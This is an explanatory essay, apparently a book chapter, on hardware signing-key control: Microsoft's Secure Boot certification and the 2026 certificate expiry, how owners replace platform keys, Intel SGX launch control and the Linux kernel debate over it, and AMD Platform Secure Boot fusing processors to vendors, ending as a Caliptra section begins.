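Every ordinary Linux installer now starts with a program that Microsoft has examined and signed. *Microsoft UEFI Certification Authority* (Cox, 2013), a Microsoft presentation to firmware engineers, described the terms. The signature was free, but applicants had to buy a $99 certificate from Symantec to prove their identity. Microsoft refused code under GPLv3, hobby projects, unfinished software and any program that would let unapproved code run. It examined loaders such as shim more closely, because signing shim in effect approves everything the distribution signs later.

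The terms have since become more demanding. Microsoft reviews each submission manually and reserves the right to refuse it, and since November 2022 it has required certain protections against memory attacks. One developer commented under Microsoft's announcement that his shim had passed the Linux community's own review and that he had bought the necessary certificate and joined Microsoft's partner programme, but that the page for enrolling in the hardware programme would not load. One complaint does not show that the service works badly, but an applicant in his position has no alternative signer whose key is already on nearly every PC.

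Microsoft can also withdraw its approval by adding a version of shim to the forbidden database. This gives Microsoft influence over how Linux works. Linux's kexec function lets a running kernel start another without restarting the PC. An attacker could use a signed Linux kernel and kexec to start a tampered copy of Windows, and Garrett expected Microsoft to respond by blocking the Linux loader. Distributions therefore restricted kexec when Secure Boot is on. Fedora's list of restrictions also includes hibernation and direct access to physical memory from ordinary programs.

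These restrictions protect Linux users too, since malware could exploit the same functions. But Garrett said that Secure Boot was mostly for Windows security and improved Linux security only "somewhat". Some readers of Edge's report complained that they used hibernation regularly and were losing it to satisfy Microsoft. An owner who needs these functions can switch off Secure Boot or shim's checks.

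The company in the laptop example can put the key for its modified kernel in either shim's list or the allowed database. If it uses shim's list and Microsoft later revokes the installed version of shim, the laptop will not start Linux until the company installs a newer one. If it uses the allowed database and starts a loader it has signed itself, it no longer needs shim. Microsoft's key exchange key is still on the laptop, however, and Microsoft can use it to approve an entry in the forbidden database against any key, including the company's. Microsoft has little reason to do this, but the company can rule it out only by removing Microsoft's key exchange key, which requires control of the platform key.

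### Replacing the platform key

James Bottomley, one of the writers of the Linux Foundation's proposal, published instructions for taking that control. Bottomley, in *Owning your Windows 8 UEFI Platform*, recommended it even to people who only ever planned to run Windows. His method uses a set of free programs called efitools, which includes a key editor named KeyTool:

1. Turn off Secure Boot, start KeyTool and save copies of the platform key and the other lists. Some PCs erase everything when they enter setup mode, so the owner may need these copies.
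2. Open the firmware menu and delete the platform key. The PC is now in setup mode. Bottomley could not give exact instructions for this step because every PC seemed to do it differently.
3. Create a new key pair on any computer and store the private half somewhere safe.
4. Use the new private key to sign two small update files. One installs the public key as the platform key, and the other removes it again.
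5. Load the first file with KeyTool. The PC returns to user mode, and its owner now holds the platform key.
6. Test the second file, which should put the PC back in setup mode without the firmware menu.
7. While in setup mode, restore Microsoft's keys from the saved copies, add new ones or leave some out. Then reinstall the platform key to turn Secure Boot back on.

An owner who uses BitLocker should find the recovery key before starting, because one of the TPM's registers records the Secure Boot keys.

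On a PC that follows the standard, the owner cannot restore the maker's platform key from the saved copy, because the PC accepts a new platform key only in a signed file and the owner does not have the maker's private key to sign one. The owner has to use the factory-reset option in the firmware menu instead. One reader found another use for the copy. His Lenovo PC had come with Lenovo's key as the platform key and only Microsoft's as a key exchange key, so replacing the platform key would have left Lenovo unable to update the databases. He therefore added Lenovo's old key to the key exchange keys, below his own platform key.

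Other readers had more trouble. One could not open the firmware menu on his HP laptop and reinstalled his system in the old BIOS mode. Another PC rejected the new platform key until its owner updated the faulty firmware. The certification rules required that owners be able to change the keys but set no standard for how easy this had to be. In 2013 Cox suggested that the industry agree on common names for the menu options and a common file format for keys.

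Cox also explained why Microsoft was wary of making enrolment too easy. Like Felten, he pointed out that the person at the keyboard may not be the owner, and he recommended a firmware password. But a password does not help when the owner makes the mistake. People tend to click "Yes" at an unfamiliar prompt so they can get on with their work, and ransomware could exploit that. Vendors had raised the same concern about the Owner Override button.

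The method also does not suit large organisations. Garrett said in 2012 that nobody had solved the problem of managing thousands of PCs that each need a person at the keyboard. He expected large buyers to persuade manufacturers to deliver PCs in setup mode or with the buyer's keys installed.

### Start-up code on graphics cards and other devices

Many graphics, network and storage cards carry a small program, called an option ROM, that the firmware runs to prepare the card before the operating system starts. Because malware could hide in an option ROM, Microsoft's *UEFI Validation Option ROM Guidance* requires certified PCs to check the ROM's signature. Card makers want their products to work in every PC, so they use Microsoft's signing service. An owner who deletes all of Microsoft's certificates therefore also blocks these cards' option ROMs.

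Bottomley warned that removing the keys might limit what the PC could do. A reader gave the example of a PC that starts from a disk attached to a storage card. If the firmware blocks the card's code, it cannot read the disk. Another reader cleared Microsoft's keys from a PC with an Nvidia GTX 980 graphics card and then had to start it in the old BIOS mode. If the blocked card drives the only screen, the owner may be unable to see the firmware menu to undo the change. Devices built into the PC are less of a problem when their drivers are part of the main firmware, which does not check those drivers a second time.

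Bottomley suggested that the owner calculate the hash of the card's code, add the hash to the allowed database and remove Microsoft's certificate. This works in principle, but the owner would have to add a new hash before updating the card's firmware or replacing the card. When he wrote the post, Bottomley did not yet have a PC with a signed option ROM that he could use to develop a tool for this.

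Until recently, an owner who kept Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate so that a graphics card would work also had to accept every third-party loader Microsoft had signed. Microsoft has replaced that certificate with two from 2023, one for loaders and one for option ROMs, so an owner can now accept cards without accepting third-party loaders.

| Allowed database | Windows | Linux through shim | Loader the owner signed | Card with Microsoft-signed code |
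|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical factory contents | Starts | Starts | Blocked | Works |
| Factory contents and the owner's key | Starts | Starts | Starts | Works |
| Owner's key only | Blocked | Blocked | Starts | Blocked |
| Owner's key and the 2023 option ROM certificate | Blocked | Blocked | Starts | Works if the signature is under the new certificate |

The last row will be more useful for new cards than for old ones, because a card whose code has only a 2011 signature still needs the 2011 certificate or an entry for the code's hash.

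### PCs with the third-party certificate switched off

Shim works only if the PC accepts Microsoft's third-party certificate, and Microsoft never required PCs in general to accept it. In 2013 Cox said that most new PCs had the certificate, but that it was "not required" and might be absent from high-security devices. In 2022 Lenovo began selling some ThinkPads with the certificate installed but switched off. It attributed this to Microsoft's requirements for "Secured-core" PCs, a category with stricter security settings.

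The setting makes sense for someone who will only ever run Windows, because they gain nothing from accepting hundreds of other programs, any of which might have a flaw that lets malware past the check. But people who want to install Linux have to find the option in the firmware menu and switch the certificate on before a Linux installer on a USB stick will start.

On the ThinkPads, someone who knows about this setting can change it in a minute, and the owner loses no rights. But the setting removes shim's main convenience, which was that people could try Linux without opening the firmware menu. If a maker omitted the certificate and also used the Windows 10 exception to leave out Custom Mode and the option to turn Secure Boot off, the owner would have no approved way to start Linux.

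### The 2026 certificate expiry

Microsoft issued the three original Secure Boot certificates in 2011 with lifetimes of about 15 years. Notebookcheck (2026), a technology news site, reported on 24 June that the first had expired that day in what it described as billions of PCs, and gave the expiry dates for all three.

| 2011 certificate | Used to approve | Expiry in 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
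| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the allowed and forbidden databases | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Third-party loaders and option ROMs | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 and Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows loader | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

A PC still starts after the certificates expire, because firmware generally ignores a certificate's date when it checks the loader's signature. Microsoft told owners in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that their PCs would start normally and continue to receive ordinary Windows updates. The PCs would not receive fixes for the Windows loader or new entries for the two databases, so they would gradually become less protected against newly discovered attacks. Secure Boot stays active because the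 firmware goes on checking signatures against the lists it has, although one reply on a Microsoft forum stated otherwise.

Replacing the certificates takes signatures from more than one company. Microsoft can approve new entries in the allowed database with its existing key exchange key, but adding its new key exchange key requires the platform key, which belongs to the PC maker. Each maker had to sign the change or include it in a firmware update. Manan and van der Hoeven's guide had told makers to keep the private platform key safe after shipping the PC, although they would probably never use it again. Makers who followed that advice needed the key in 2026 to sign the change.

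What an owner had to do depended on the PC:

- **Supported versions of Windows.** Most owners had to do nothing. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) announced in February that the new certificates were arriving with the monthly updates.
- **PCs with older firmware.** Some owners first had to install a firmware update from the PC maker.
- **Windows 10 without extended support.** Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* reported that these PCs would not receive the certificates. Their owners had to join the extended support programme, upgrade or add the certificates themselves.
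- **Self-built PCs.** According to Notebookcheck, owners might have to update the motherboard's firmware and then choose an option such as "Restore Factory Keys".
- **Company PCs.** Microsoft advised administrators to install the makers' firmware updates first, and then to check each PC's event log for an error showing that the certificates were missing.
- **PCs with Secure Boot off.** Owners did not need to do anything.

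Owners who had enrolled their own keys needed to take more care. Under the certification rules, restoring the factory settings erases custom keys, so anyone who followed the advice for self-built PCs would have to enrol their keys again. Owners who had replaced the platform key could not use the update signed by the PC maker, because their PCs no longer accepted the maker's signature. They had to sign Microsoft's new key exchange key themselves, which is quick with Bottomley's tools, but only for someone who still has the private key.

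The main problem that Microsoft and the trade press described was that some PCs did not receive the new certificates. PC Perspective's *Updating The Expiring Secure Boot Certificates* (2026) criticised Microsoft for sending some owners to their PC makers without listing the affected models. It expected many owners never to notice, since their PCs keep working. A contributor to another Microsoft forum, who did not work for the company, warned that faulty firmware could make a PC freeze during the update or, in an unlikely worst case, leave it unable to start by itself. He did not say that either had happened, but he gave the risk as Microsoft's reason for introducing the certificates gradually.

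The change also affects people who have never run Windows on their PCs. Without Windows Update, they have to get the new certificates through the PC maker's firmware updates, a Linux update tool such as fwupd, or the firmware menu. Copies of shim with a 2011 signature still start on PCs that have the 2011 third-party certificate. A PC with only that certificate will not start a new Linux installer whose shim has only a 2023 signature until the owner adds the new certificate or turns Secure Boot off.

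## Intel SGX and the key that approved enclaves

An owner who holds every Secure Boot key on a PC decides which operating system starts. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, runs a program in memory that even the operating system cannot read. On the first processors with SGX, an owner who held all the Secure Boot keys still needed Intel's approval to make full use of it. Intel later let owners choose which of these programs could run, but it kept control of the certificates that let the programs prove their identity to anyone else.

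### What an enclave protects

An enclave is a protected program together with its data. The processor stops all other software, including the operating system and the firmware, from reading the enclave's memory, and encrypts that memory before it leaves the chip. Enclaves resemble Palladium's agents, but SGX has no secure input or output, and the processor isolates enclaves without a nexus.

*Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, gives the example of a cloud service that processes confidential medical images. Suppose a hospital wants to use the service without letting the cloud company, which owns the server, see the images. The hospital uploads them encrypted and gives the decryption key only to an enclave, which decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the encrypted files can run outside the enclave.

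The server's operating system loads the enclave's initial code, so that code is not secret. The processor hashes the code as it loads, and the hospital asks for an attestation of that hash before sending the key. Unlike a TPM's report, which covers the software that started on the whole machine, an SGX report covers only the enclave, so the hospital does not have to approve the cloud company's operating system.

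Each developer also signs their enclaves with their own key. The processor therefore identifies an enclave by the hash of its contents and the hash of its developer's public key.

### Launch control on the first chips

On the first SGX chips, starting an enclave required both the developer's signature and a token from the launch enclave, a special enclave that Intel wrote and signed. Only the launch enclave could obtain the secret key that made a token valid. The launch enclave could not issue a token for itself, so the processor started it without one after checking that Intel had signed it. According to the KVM Forum presentation *Intel SGX* (2018), these chips had Intel's key built in, so the owner could not substitute another.

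Anyone could run an enclave in debug mode, but debug mode lets software outside the enclave read and change its memory, so the enclave's contents are not protected. To run an enclave outside debug mode, the developer needed Intel's approval. Andy Lutomirski, a Linux kernel developer, described the system in *SGX notes from KS/LPC* (2017). In a follow-up the same day, he wrote that, as far as he knew, developers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement just to learn how to apply, and that he had not signed it and did not expect to.

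Greg Wettstein, who ran a small security company, summarised Intel's published licence terms in the mailing-list discussion of *Intel Secure Guard Extensions* (Sakkinen, 2016). The terms required developers to promise not to write malicious or privacy-invading software. Wettstein thought Intel was motivated more by worries about misuse than by a wish for control. Pavel Machek, another participant, doubted that the promise would stop anyone, since a spyware company could claim that its program was "just collecting some anonymous statistics".

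### Costan and Devadas's criticism

Costan and Devadas called launch control perhaps the most troubling finding of their analysis. Intel's official documents barely described the launch enclave, but according to its patents, the tokens were meant to ensure that each enclave's author had a business relationship with Intel. Costan and Devadas acknowledged that the patents probably described an early design and that Intel's current plans might differ. They also thought SGX was not yet secure enough to rely on, so the licensing mattered little. If SGX improved, however, Intel's near-monopoly in desktop and server processors would let it decide which software companies succeeded.

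Costan and Devadas also argued that the owner did not need the launch enclave. Only the operating system can load and start an enclave, and it has access to the enclave's initial contents and signature when it does. It therefore has at least as much information as the launch enclave and can apply any rule the owner chooses. A cloud company, for instance, could limit which enclaves its customers run. They concluded that the launch enclave made sense only as a way to enforce a policy that did not benefit the owner.

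Intel's approval might still have kept malware out of enclaves. An attacker could write an innocent-looking enclave that attests to the attacker's server, receives an encrypted malicious program and runs it where antivirus software cannot inspect it. Costan and Devadas accepted that this would defeat scanners that search memory for known patterns. But an enclave has no more privileges than an ordinary program and needs the operating system to open files or use the network, so security software can still monitor what it does. Austin Hemmelgarn, a participant in the 2016 discussion, considered the risk serious enough that he would turn SGX off on any desktop PC he controlled.

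Costan and Devadas's conclusion is slightly too strong. The operating system can enforce the owner's rules only while the owner controls it. Intel's check would have kept working after an intruder took over the kernel, and could have stopped the intruder from hiding code in an unapproved enclave. But the processor could provide the same protection with a key the owner chose.

### Flexible Launch Control

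Intel's later processors replaced the built-in value with four 64-bit registers, which together hold the SHA-256 hash of the accepted launch key. Intel calls this Flexible Launch Control. An enclave starts without a token if the hash of its signing key matches the one in the registers. During start-up, the firmware sets whether the operating system can write to the registers. A timeline in *SGX Upstreaming Story* (Sakkinen, 2019) dates the launch of Gemini Lake, an early processor family with this feature, to December 2017.

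One way to use the registers was to install a different launch enclave, which Jarkko Sakkinen, the Intel engineer who led the Linux work, proposed for Linux in 2018. The kernel developers eventually chose a simpler method, which the Linux kernel documentation's *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* describes. Just before starting an enclave, the driver writes the hash of that enclave's signing key to the registers. The key then always matches, so the kernel decides whether the enclave starts.

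| Step | First chips, Intel's key only | Later chips under Linux, registers writable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer signs the enclave. | The developer signs the enclave. |
| 2 | The developer obtains Intel's approval. | The developer needs no outside approval. |
| 3 | The operating system loads the enclave and the processor hashes it. | The operating system loads the enclave and the processor hashes it. |
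| 4 | Intel's launch enclave issues a token. | The kernel writes the hash of the developer's key to the registers. |
| 5 | The processor checks the signature and the token. | The processor checks the signature and compares the key with the registers. |
| 6 | The enclave starts. | The enclave starts. |

The owner gains this control only if the firmware leaves the registers unlocked. On most machines the maker signs the firmware, so an owner whose firmware has no setting to leave them unlocked cannot add one. A developer who replied to Sakkinen (2018) feared that a "daft firmware vendor" might lock the registers to some other company's key, which would inconvenience owners and "add no security at all".

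### The Linux developers' condition

Sakkinen first submitted an SGX driver for Linux on 25 April 2016, when every chip with SGX accepted only Intel's key for approving enclaves. Machek asked what the non-evil uses were. Lutomirski suggested using an enclave to protect the private key that a person uses to log in to other computers, so that an intruder with full control of the operating system could not copy it. He added that Intel would have to approve the enclave. Machek replied that the idea now "certainly looks evil".

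On 27 April Ingo Molnar, a maintainer of the kernel's x86 code, made it a condition of accepting SGX that the hardware's owner be able to start enclaves "without having to sign the enclave with any external party". Sakkinen answered on 6 May that future chips would have the registers. He added that Intel's licensing process covered only Windows, so Linux users could run only debug enclaves. Thomas Gleixner, another x86 maintainer, said this made the feature "pretty useless" and that Linux support would wait for the new chips.

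Sakkinen then asked whether the driver could go into "staging", an area of the kernel for unfinished code, so people could experiment with it. Gleixner refused on 9 May, asking how anyone could experiment without a launch enclave for Linux. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who ran staging, also refused because he did not accept code that the responsible maintainers opposed.

Lutomirski compared SGX to graphics drivers, which Linux accepts only if open-source programs exist that can use them. He argued that no such programs could exist for SGX under Intel's rules. Someone who received the source code of an approved enclave and changed a line would have needed Intel's approval to run the modified enclave with full protection.

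The developers also disagreed about whether the registers should be rewritable. Sakkinen initially said that software could set them only once each time the machine started. Wettstein welcomed this because trusted start-up code could then lock in the owner's key. Lutomirski asked what attack the lock would prevent, since an intruder could restart the machine, bypass the trusted start-up code and launch any enclave. He also pointed out that Intel's manual described the registers as rewritable. The Linux driver now relies on rewriting them.

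The work took another four and a half years. In October 2020, Intel engineer Christopherson (2020) wrote that Linux was "unlikely" to support machines with locked registers. By November, he wrote in *x86/cpufeatures* (2020) that it "does not and will not" support them, because locked registers take launch decisions away from the kernel. The x86 maintainers accepted the change on 17 November as *x86/{cpufeatures,msr}: Add Intel SGX Launch Control hardware bits* (2020), and SGX support reached users in Linux 5.11 in February 2021. However, KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, may offer SGX to a guest system even when the registers are locked.

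The refusal gave server makers a commercial reason to leave the registers unlocked, because Linux would not otherwise run enclaves on their machines. Owners of x86 PCs had gained the right to enrol Secure Boot keys in a similar way, through the terms Microsoft set for PC makers. The refusal probably did not cause Intel to design the registers, since Intel's manual already described them when the 2016 discussion began.

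### What stayed with Intel

Flexible Launch Control did not let owners certify an enclave's report. In the original attestation scheme, each processor left the factory with two secrets in its fuses. Intel kept a copy of the first, which let its servers verify that a processor was genuine and help it obtain an attestation key. The chip generated the second secret internally, so Intel never knew it. The attestation key belonged to a group signature scheme, which hid which processor had signed, much as direct anonymous attestation did.

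When the hospital asks for an attestation, the process has four steps:

1. The image-processing enclave asks the processor for a report. The processor fills in the enclave's hash and its signer's identity, and the enclave can add only a short message.
2. The processor authenticates the report with a key that only Intel's "quoting enclave" can obtain.
3. The quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key.
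4. The hospital verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

The cloud company's operating system stores the attestation key, but only in encrypted form. To decrypt it, an enclave needs another key, which the processor derives partly from the identity of the enclave's signer. An enclave that the company has signed receives a different key than Intel's enclaves do, so it cannot decrypt the attestation key. Changing the launch registers affects which enclaves start, but not which keys the processor gives them.

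Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors and kept it in servers. It also introduced Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), which let a data centre run its own attestation service. Under DCAP, a quoting enclave on the server creates an attestation key. A second enclave, signed by Intel, certifies the attestation key with a key specific to that processor. Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key. The cloud company can download the certificates in advance, so nobody has to contact Intel for each attestation. The hospital still has to follow the certificates back to Intel's root key to verify that the processor is genuine.

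DCAP allows the company to write its own quoting enclave, which it could program to sign false reports. But the evidence the hospital receives identifies the quoting enclave's signer, so the hospital would see the company's key instead of Intel's and could reject the report.

These protections depend on secrets staying inside the processor. *SGAxe* exploited a processor flaw to extract an attestation key from Intel's own enclaves, which made it possible to pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Intel can respond to such flaws with updates and new keys, because the provisioning key is derived partly from the processor's security version, and a verifier can refuse outdated versions. Physical attacks are also a concern, since the owner has the machine. According to the kernel documentation, SGX processors from Ice Lake onwards no longer use the hash tree that detected tampering with encrypted memory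 and the replay of old contents.

### Why owner control did not make attestation worthless

Suppose the cloud company changes the image-processing enclave to secretly keep a copy of every image. If the registers are writable, the company can sign and start the new version without anyone else's approval. But the processor reports the new hash, so the hospital withholds the decryption key and the enclave cannot read the images.

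Intel's original launch check would have added little protection for the hospital. A token showed that Intel's launch enclave had approved an enclave, not that the approved enclave was the program the hospital had chosen. A dishonest developer with Intel's approval could have written an enclave that copied images, and the hospital would have needed the attestation to detect it. Lutomirski therefore rejected the claim that launch control was a root of trust, calling it "just licensing" and writing that the trust model would work fully without it.

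Owner Override, by contrast, would have let the company report the original hash while running the altered enclave. With Flexible Launch Control, the owner can choose the accepted signer but cannot falsify the report, so the hospital does not have to trust the owner.

A rival film player no longer needs Intel's approval, but a film service can still lock customers in by refusing to send its films to that player.

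## AMD server processors fused to one signing key

Software can rewrite the SGX launch registers, so an owner can switch to a different signer. AMD's Platform Secure Boot stores its equivalent setting in fuses inside the processor. Once a manufacturer has set these fuses, nobody can reset them, and the processor starts only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

The feature addresses a gap in UEFI Secure Boot. An owner who has replaced every UEFI key still relies on the firmware to check signatures against those keys. In *Roots of Trust are difficult* (2023), a post on his blog mjg59, Garrett points out that the firmware's own report of whether it is trustworthy is useless, because malicious firmware can give a false one. A TPM doesn't help, because its record depends on the same firmware. Something else therefore has to check the firmware before it runs.

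### How the processor checks the firmware

AMD's chips contain a small separate processor for security tasks. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024), an analysis by a security company, and Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust*, an account by a large internet services company, describe what happens when the machine powers on:

1. The security processor runs code built into the chip. The main cores, which will later run the operating system, stay off.
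2. It reads AMD's root public key from flash memory on the motherboard and checks it against a hash inside the chip.
3. It uses AMD's key to check a certificate for the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. The certificate includes an ID number for the manufacturer, which has to match the number in the fuses.
4. It uses the manufacturer's key to check the signature on the first part of the firmware.
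5. If every check succeeds, the main cores start. If one fails, they stay off and the machine does not start.

The manufacturer's own code then checks the rest of the firmware, and UEFI Secure Boot checks the operating system's loader.

AMD says the fuses bind the processor to the manufacturer's signing key. The fuses that IOActive and Cloudflare describe do this indirectly. They hold the manufacturer's ID number, a model number and some settings, and AMD's certificate links the ID to the key. An owner who generates a firmware-signing key therefore needs AMD to certify it.

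AMD ships its processors unlocked. *Defense in-depth*, a Dell technical note (Khatri and Phelps, 2019), states that the chip permanently stores a Dell ID the first time it powers on in a Dell server, typically in Dell's factory. The same happens to a new processor that a customer buys separately and installs in a Dell server.

Intel's Boot Guard also checks the manufacturer's signature before the firmware runs. According to a reader's comment on ServeTheHome, a server review site, the main difference is that Intel puts the fuses in the chipset, a separate chip soldered to the motherboard. The owner still cannot install their own firmware on that board, but can move the processor to another company's board.

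### What ServeTheHome found

In 2018, while reviewing a Dell PowerEdge R7415 server, ServeTheHome tried several processors in it, including an inexpensive eight-core EPYC 7251. That processor worked in the Dell, but afterwards it would not work in the site's other test machines. The reviewers could move a processor freely between Supermicro and Tyan servers until they had put it in a Dell.

Two years later, ServeTheHome found that many server buyers and resellers still did not know about the lock. It published the manufacturers' explanations in September 2020 in *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*.

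AMD described the feature as a defence against remote attackers who try to plant malware in firmware, and let each manufacturer decide whether to use it. Dell said it turned the feature on because such attacks were becoming more common and more sophisticated, and it "wanted to err on the side of security". Dell acknowledged that the processor could then be moved only to another PowerEdge server, but thought few customers needed to move processors elsewhere when they retired old equipment.

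HPE first told ServeTheHome that it used the feature too, then corrected itself after the article appeared. HPE puts the permanent key in its own management controller, a separate chip that supervises the server, and does not fuse the processor. Its customers still can't replace the firmware with their own, but they can reuse the processor in another company's server. A vendor can thus lock the firmware without locking the processor. Someone who can tamper with the motherboard may find Dell's method harder to defeat, because the check takes place inside the processor.

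### Later changes

Lenovo confirmed in April 2021 that it was locking the processors in its EPYC servers, as ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reported. A buyer had already found the same lock on Threadripper Pro workstations. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* later described the lock on the next generation of Threadripper Pro chips.

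By January 2022 the practice had reached small office desktops, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*. One owner who installed a replacement processor reported that the desktop offered a way to leave new processors unlocked, but Lenovo had already fused the original one. A reader who had ordered about 250 similar desktops found that the supplied processor did not work in any of the other companies' motherboards he tried.

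Laptop makers were slower to adopt the feature. IOActive tested a selection of AMD laptops and found the feature off on almost all of them. Acer replied that the feature was optional. Lenovo said the feature had become standard on its consumer laptops in 2022, but that turning it on in older ones might frustrate customers if anything went wrong.

Dell continued to fuse processors in the factory in 2024, according to its *Securing the Digital Frontier* (2024). Dell (2026), a paper updated for the company's newest servers, still lists both Platform Secure Boot and Boot Guard among their protections. Owners of some machines can now at least see the setting. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem Server with AMD EPYC processor (4th Gen) UEFI Manual* (2024) describes a setup screen that shows whether the processor is "Fused" or "Unfused".

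### The effect on resale

A fused processor can move between servers from the same manufacturer. Dell's marketing document *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* suggests otherwise by describing the feature as "Lock CPU to server to prevent swaps", but Dell's 2024 paper explains that the lock is to the signing key. If the lock were to one motherboard, the owner of a server in ServeTheHome's example would lose two processors worth $10,000 when a $600 motherboard failed.

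The lock mainly affects people who sell processors separately from servers. Some buyers order a server with a cheap processor, replace it with a better one from another seller and resell the original. Recyclers take apart retired servers, especially those built for large cloud companies, because few other customers can use the whole machine. In both cases, a fused processor is worth less because fewer people can use it. As one reader pointed out, the first owner bears part of this loss because recyclers offer less for the old servers.

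The buyer of a used processor can't tell by looking whether someone has fused it. Even knowing which server model it came from may not be enough, because a manufacturer could load the same motherboard with differently signed firmware for different customers. ServeTheHome advised sellers to record where each processor came from. It expected the lock to create more electronic waste, while Dell pointed to its recycling services.

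The site also suggested an "un-securable" setting that would permanently exclude a processor from secure servers, so that it could be sold for use elsewhere. IOActive later found that setting the fuses can already do something similar by permanently disabling Platform Secure Boot, but only on a processor that nobody has locked yet. An owner could protect a new processor's resale value this way but would lose the firmware check, and could not unlock a processor that Dell had already fused.

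### Cloudflare's key

Cloudflare runs its own data centres and had already replaced Microsoft's UEFI keys with its own. Around 2020 it decided to use AMD's feature to protect the firmware as well. It buys its servers from a contract manufacturer, which could prepare firmware specifically for Cloudflare.

The manufacturer generated a key pair for signing Cloudflare's firmware and sent the public key to AMD. AMD certified the key, and the manufacturer built and signed a new firmware image. Cloudflare then installed the image on a few servers that had been running unsigned firmware, and fused the processors when the servers restarted.

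To test the result, Cloudflare put the old unsigned firmware back on one machine, which then failed to start. Its engineers reinstalled the signed version through the management controller, and the server worked again, so the failed check had not destroyed the processor.

Cloudflare had more influence over this arrangement than Dell's customers have, but the manufacturer held the private key. Cloudflare took more control of its servers with processors from Ampere, another chip company. In 2023 it described adding a hash of its own firmware-signing key to the fuses on those chips. Ampere still uses its root key to approve the chip's lowest-level firmware, but Cloudflare signs the UEFI firmware itself.

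| | Dell customer | Cloudflare's AMD servers | Cloudflare's Ampere servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs the UEFI firmware? | Dell | The contract manufacturer, for Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| Where can a resold processor work? | In compatible Dell servers | In compatible servers with firmware signed for Cloudflare | In compatible servers with firmware signed by Cloudflare |
| What happens if the signer disappears? | The server starts but gets no new firmware | The same, unless someone takes over the key or AMD certifies another | The same for a later owner who has no access to the key |

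Cloudflare's processors are probably harder to resell than Dell's. A used Dell processor works in a very common range of servers, while one fused for Cloudflare needs firmware that no other company normally has. Cloudflare could sell complete servers with the signed firmware installed, but the new owner would depend on Cloudflare or its manufacturer for every update, just as the owner of a Dell-locked processor depends on Dell.

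If the signer goes out of business, the servers keep working because they need only the public key to check the firmware they already have. But the owner can no longer fix newly discovered flaws or install firmware from anyone else. AMD could help by certifying a replacement key for the same manufacturer ID. Another fuse setting determines whether a locked processor also accepts firmware signed with AMD's own key. If the owner leaves this option open, AMD could sign new firmware after the manufacturer disappears, but AMD would have to agree to do so, and the owner has to trust it with the power to sign firmware for the machine.

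A stolen key is a more urgent problem. Cloudflare's description of the design suggests that someone who stole the manufacturer's private key could sign malicious firmware and reuse the certificate AMD had already issued, although Cloudflare writes that the leak of a single private key would not compromise the system. A key revision number in the fuses lets the manufacturer move to a new key and make the processor reject the old one. The number has four bits and each revision uses one, so a processor can change keys at most four times.

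### The case for a permanent fuse

Malware in the firmware can survive a reinstallation of the operating system, and IOActive notes that it can also be made to resist ordinary firmware updates. If software could reset the fuses, malware that had taken over the server could reset them too. A physical reset switch would stop remote attackers but not a dishonest technician or someone who intercepted the server during delivery. The large customers for whom manufacturers design these servers worry about all of these attackers, and ServeTheHome found that those customers had asked for this protection.

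Several readers proposed a processor that would erase its secret keys if it detected unfamiliar firmware, then start normally. This would make resale easy and keep a thief from using the keys to decrypt the previous owner's data. But an attacker who only wanted to spy on future work could install malicious firmware and let the processor erase its keys. The server would start, and the owner might notice only that some encrypted data no longer opened. A permanent fuse adds security because it prevents the server from starting with that firmware.

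Dell says the feature protects against local as well as remote attackers, but someone with enough time at the server could replace the fused processor with a new one that accepts any firmware. Cloudflare had no way to check the fuses by remote attestation when it published its account, so it could not have used a signed report to detect such a swap.

Leaving a processor unfused is also risky, because an attacker with enough control could set the fuses first. IOActive warned that malware could permanently turn off the protection, and some ServeTheHome readers feared that malware could make processors useless by locking them to a key nobody had. An owner who wants the protection has good reason to fuse the processor early.

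### Why the purchaser has to negotiate before delivery

A purchaser can accept the factory settings for UEFI Secure Boot and change them years later. Dell even lets customers remove every standard certificate from the UEFI lists. But they cannot change who signs the firmware underneath, because Dell has usually set the processor's fuses before the server leaves the factory. Later owners cannot gain that control either, even if they pay more or prove they own the server.

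A buyer who cares about fusing has to raise it while the manufacturer still wants the order. Cloudflare could get firmware signed specifically for it because it bought many servers from a company that built them to order. Someone buying one server usually has no option except to choose a manufacturer that does not fuse processors. HPE's first answer was wrong, which is a reason to get the manufacturer's policy in writing.

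The agreement also has to cover updates. IOActive found that firmware built to fuse a processor does so automatically the first time the processor starts with it, and Cloudflare fused servers already running by installing such firmware. A routine update can therefore permanently lock a server that arrived unfused to one signing key, unless the manufacturer has promised to ask first.

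## Firmware signed by both vendor and owner in Caliptra and OpenTitan

A locked AMD server processor runs only firmware signed with one particular key, which the purchaser rarely holds. Two open-source designs also give the owner a signing key. In Caliptra, the vendor and the owner both sign the same firmware, while in OpenTitan the chip's maker signs the lowest layer of code and the owner signs the layers above it.

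Caliptra is a small root of trust that chip designers build into a larger chip. Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia helped write it. The project began at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, now hosts the code. The current specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (version 2.1), covers data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards, storage drives and accelerators. Caliptra's designers intend chip makers to use the published hardware design and firmware unmodified. Outsiders can therefore inspect the design, but they must still trust the manufacturer to have built it faithfully.

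### How Caliptra checks its firmware

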